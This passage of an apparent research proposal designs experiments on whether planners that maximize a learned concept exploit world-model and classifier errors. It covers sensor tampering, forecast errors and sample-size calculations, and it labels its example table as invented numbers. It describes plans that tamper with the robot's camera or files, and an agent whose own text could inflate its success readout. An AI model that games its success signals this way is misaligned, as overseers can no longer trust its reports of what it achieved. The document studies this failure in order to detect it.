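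Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, optimized a more abstract concept, "failure". They fitted a classifier for it to a world model's latent states, then trained a controller inside the model to avoid the states marked as failures. When a simulated car drove into a hazard missing from the training data, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. In another task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starts, the robot failed 41% of the time alone, 30% with the controller as a safeguard, and 20% when the safeguard also treated uncertain predictions as failures. That last change raised the share of unfinished tasks from 1% to 8%. Seo and colleagues didn't vary the search budget or separate wrong forecasts from wrong classifications,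 which the diamond test would do.

For each problem, the researchers would save the simulator's state and then, at each budget:

1. Run the search and record the readout on the state that the model predicts for the chosen plan, c(ẑ).
2. Carry out the plan and record the readout on the state reached, c′(z), using the robot's own camera and files as the plan left them.
3. Apply a frozen copy of the encoder and readout to the view that an untouched camera would have had, and record c(z). A simulator can draw this view even when the card covers the lens.
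4. Record from the simulator whether a real diamond is in the room, y.
5. Restore the saved state and move to the next budget, without giving the planner any of the results.

The diamond test needs to measure every plan after the same number of steps. Otherwise, a plan that sets the diamond on the stand and then knocks it out of the window might count as a success. *PhyLatent* (2026) used a similar rule, comparing predicted and realized costs after 25 steps even if a plan had reached the goal earlier.

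The next table uses invented numbers for one planner on 100 problems. It gives the number of problems in which each reading is above 0.5.

| Plans compared | Predicted state reads high | State reached reads high | Frozen copy reads high | Real diamond in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 44 | 44 | 43 |
| 100 | 80 | 73 | 73 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 82 | 80 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 74 | 65 | 47 |

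With 10,000 plans, the planner predicts success on all 100 problems, but the robot's own reading after the plan runs is high in only 74, so 26 plans failed through forecast errors. The frozen copy's reading is high in 65, so nine more plans tampered with the camera or the files. A real diamond is present in 47, so the other 18 are classification errors. Comparing the forecast only with the robot's own reading would reveal 26 of the 53 failures.

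Subtracting the columns works only if every failure fits one of these patterns. A real diamond that rolls out of view would lower the frozen copy's count without lowering the true count, so researchers should label each plan separately. They should also record which problems the planner solved at a smaller budget. If it solved 78 problems at one budget or another, its final plans failed on 31 of them, an adversarial rate of 40%.

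### Controls

The curve for the retargeted planner means little without others to compare it with.

- **The original goal.** The same planner pursues a goal picture, which shows how much it exploits the world model anyway. This can be a poor standard. In Singh's test, the usual cost stopped rising with distance at about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could look like progress. A retargeted planner might beat the original and still exploit its concept at large budgets.
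- **A random direction.** The planner maximizes a readout with random weights, scaled to vary as much over the recordings as the diamond readout does. No fact about the room corresponds to it, so only the predicted and reached readings are comparable. If they drift apart as fast as they do for the diamond, the drift comes from the world model and not from the concept.
- **The same goal as an instruction.** A small trained network turns the sentence "a diamond is in the room" into a target latent state, and the planner pursues that. If the instructed planner fails as often, the edit isn't to blame.
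- **More and less training data near the goal.** The researchers train copies of the world model on recordings in which glass copies of diamonds appear never, rarely or often. Seo and colleagues used a similar contrast with their car. One set of recordings never entered the forbidden region, and another added 50 random drives that could.

A fifth arm, in which the simulator makes the forecasts, would show which failures remain when every forecast is exact.

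### What each position predicts

If prediction keeps concepts accurate, the number of rooms with a real diamond should rise with the budget and then level off. Most remaining failures should be forecast errors, which should be rarer in the copies that had more data near the goal. If planning leads to places where nothing tested the concept, the predicted reading should keep rising while the number of real diamonds peaks and then falls, as in the invented table.

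Both sides can accept that more data would reduce forecast errors, so classification errors are a better test of who is right. Someone who trusts prediction expects that a model that has seen many glass copies break and weigh too little will distinguish them from diamonds, and that this will improve the readout. A sceptic expects the readout to keep accepting copies unless someone labels them, and expects these errors to make up a growing share of the failures as the forecasts improve.

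Testing Turner's position requires a separate arm, because CEM can't reflect on its own search. The planner in that arm could record its failures and choose its own budget, or consider only plans that resemble the recordings. Turner would expect its success to level off where the plain planner's success declines. Byrnes's objection implies that these changes would help with the flicked diamond but not with the liemond. In the designs with learned searches, Shah would expect a redirected network to solve few problems at any budget.

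Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured a curve of this kind with deliberately added errors. A trained robot-control network proposed up to 75 short action sequences, a simulator scored them, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers gave the scoring simulator noisy object positions, or an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly, then scored the chosen actions again in an exact simulator. Over 60 tasks with ten runs each, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed simulators and to 49.8% with the exact one. On average, the errors removed about half of the benefit of searching.

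Some tasks did show a reversal. In one group, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 proposals to 70% at 75, but Khattar and colleagues chose these examples because they show the effect. More systematically, when the researchers chose only among actions that the flawed simulator scored as safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75, using the same saved situations. A filter that relies on the simulator's own predictions can't catch these mistakes. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores, much like the softer rule that one of Wei Dai's critics favoured, raised safe completion by about four points for the two arm errors and by one point for the noisy positions.

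Both scores used the same rule, so the gap between them reflects only forecast error. Classification errors can be larger. Khattar and colleagues cite Bakshi and Bose, who found that planning with a reward learned from human preferences cut the true result by up to 76%.

The search budgets should rise by factors of ten, since Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a small search to a larger one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* also gives a warning sign that estimates the risk of searching too much from the scores alone. The test could check whether this sign appears before the number of real diamonds begins to fall, which would make it useful.

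### How many problems the test needs

The adversarial rate counts only problems that the planner solved at some budget, so those problems are the sample. Suppose the true rate is 10% for the instructed planner and 30% for the retargeted one. The usual formula for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, gives the number of solved problems per arm:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

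The factor 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates, n is about 62. Testing a planner that solves 80% of problems at some budget, roughly CEM's success rate with DINO-WM on Wall, would take 78 starts per arm.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more solved problems. Telling 10% from 20% takes 199 per arm, and telling 5% from 10% takes 435. Making three comparisons between the retargeted planner and its controls, each at a stricter significance threshold of 1.7%, raises the 62 per arm to 83. Comparing one kind of failure at a time also takes more. If a third of the failures in each arm were classification errors, detecting the difference in those alone would take roughly 200 solved problems per arm.

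Even a planner that lost none of 62 solved problems could have a true loss rate of nearly 5%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 solved problems without a loss. Using the same starts in every arm reduces the noise. Tian and colleagues did this and applied a sign test to the problems that only one of two methods solved. But all these figures describe a single trained model. The two studies that disagreed about DINO-WM on Wall used different trained copies, so the whole test should run on several copies.

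### An edited target in a puzzle-playing network

A second design would use a search that the network learned. The Sokoban agents are good candidates because Taufeeque and colleagues have traced how their plans grow. An edit could write a target mark onto an empty square and remove the real one, and the simulator would record whether a box ends up on the newly marked square. To increase the search budget, researchers could make the agent stand still before its first move, as Bush and colleagues did, since each step of waiting gives the network three extra rounds of computation. Comparing the planned route with the real pushes would show forecast errors.

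Retargeting a Sokoban agent's search would test whether it accepts a new target, but would probably reveal little exploitation, because a "target square" is a mark on the board and a planner has hardly any way to satisfy that concept falsely. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up of preliminary research, calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban. A better test would train a new agent on levels with varying goals, such as gathering boxes, separating them or keeping a door clear. The agent might develop a general representation of its goal, and researchers could then replace that goal with a learned concept the network could easily misjudge on unusual boards, such as "this level is still solvable".

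*Searching for Goals* describes a similar attempt with an agent of about five million weights that plays Craftax, a Minecraft-like game. Readouts for the agent's possible goals were accurate, but readouts fitted to the raw game state were just as accurate, and adding the readouts' vectors to the agent's activations didn't make it pursue other goals. The author then trained copies of the agent on different rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. The author concluded that the agent has no general search to redirect, only reflexes tied to particular goals, which the transplant strengthens. If so, the transplant can't show what a search would do with a new target.

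### A language-model agent in a simulated task

In the third design, a language model acts in a simulated warehouse or household while a program tracks the simulation's complete state. The researchers find a concept in the model's activity, such as "the order is complete". They then have the model draft N plans, where N is the search budget, predict where each one leads, and carry out the one that its own readout of the concept rates highest. Engineers wrote this search around the model, so testing the model's own planner would require a further version that edits the model's internal goal.

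There is some evidence that language models represent the variables this test would edit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that when GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, acted in a grid world, its internal activity contained rough maps of its own position and the goal's. This activity also encoded longer plans before the model reasoned in writing, but mostly the next move afterwards. An edit might therefore work before the written reasoning and fail after it, so the test should try both. Irrelevant cues that looked like goals also biased the agent, so the simulated task should include some as decoys.

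*Features as Rewards* tested increasingly large searches against a language model's own features. For each false claim, the model generated up to 256 attempts at a correction or retraction, and probes chose among them. The share of claims successfully corrected or withdrawn kept rising up to 256 attempts, and was nearly 15 points higher than when the model graded its own attempts in words. This is some evidence that moderate searches don't exploit the probes. But another language model judged success, in much the same way as it had labelled the probes' training data, so the probes may share its mistakes and the comparison would miss them. The researchers checked many of its verdicts by hand, but using a program that tracks the warehouse as the judge would remove the problem.

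Tampering takes a different form here because the agent's own text becomes part of its input. If the agent writes "the order is now complete", the sentence alone might raise the readout. The researchers should therefore give the frozen copy only the program's report of what happened. The instruction control is simple because they can put the same goal in the prompt.

### What could mislead

A damaged network can look like one that exploits its target, because it also fails more often. Exploitation produces a high reading and no diamond, whereas damage usually produces a low reading or an aimless plan. Random edits of the same size and a check on ordinary tasks help distinguish the two. Weak edits can also look like exploitation. In *Understanding and Controlling* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the maze study, redirection succeeded less often as the mazes grew. If researchers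 raised the budget and the difficulty together, they might mistake a weakening edit for a search that was finding flaws in its target.

The readout may never have represented the concept. One check is to fit the same kind of readout to the raw input, as the Craftax author did. If it does just as well, the network may not have computed anything that its planner uses. The latent state may also lack the information the readout needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes safe and unsafe states that share one latent state, so a filter has to treat them alike. Before any search, researchers should collect pairs of rooms that differ only in whether the stone is real and check that the readout separates them. If it doesn't, the readout was already wrong, and the search only exposed the error.

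Some failures occur because the planner searched too little, and the known-solution check that Jia and colleagues used would find them. If the readout scores a scripted plan that fetches the diamond above everything the planner tried, the failure isn't evidence of exploitation. The distance to the goal should also be the same in every arm, because when PushT goals were placed twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures changed from missed solutions to plans that the cost function wrongly rated better than a real solution.

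The average size of the forecast errors can point to the wrong cause. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* compared 300 shared plans from each start. In 14 of 16 model-task combinations, most of the error was a shift common to all the plans, which tends to matter less for choosing between them. In six of those 14, correcting the errors specific to each plan improved the ranking more than correcting the larger shared error did. Errors can also cancel, as they seem to have done in the TwoRoom tests of *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*. A decline in the exact-forecast arm therefore doesn't show that the forecasts had been harmless.

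The choice of planner can also decide the result. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tracked the gap between predicted and real cost on 50 PointMaze problems. The gap grew steadily for a gradient-based planner but stayed near zero for CEM. A test that used only CEM on an easy task could therefore judge a concept safe when a different search would exploit it. Testers should run at least two kinds of search and set the tasks, budgets and comparisons before they see any results.
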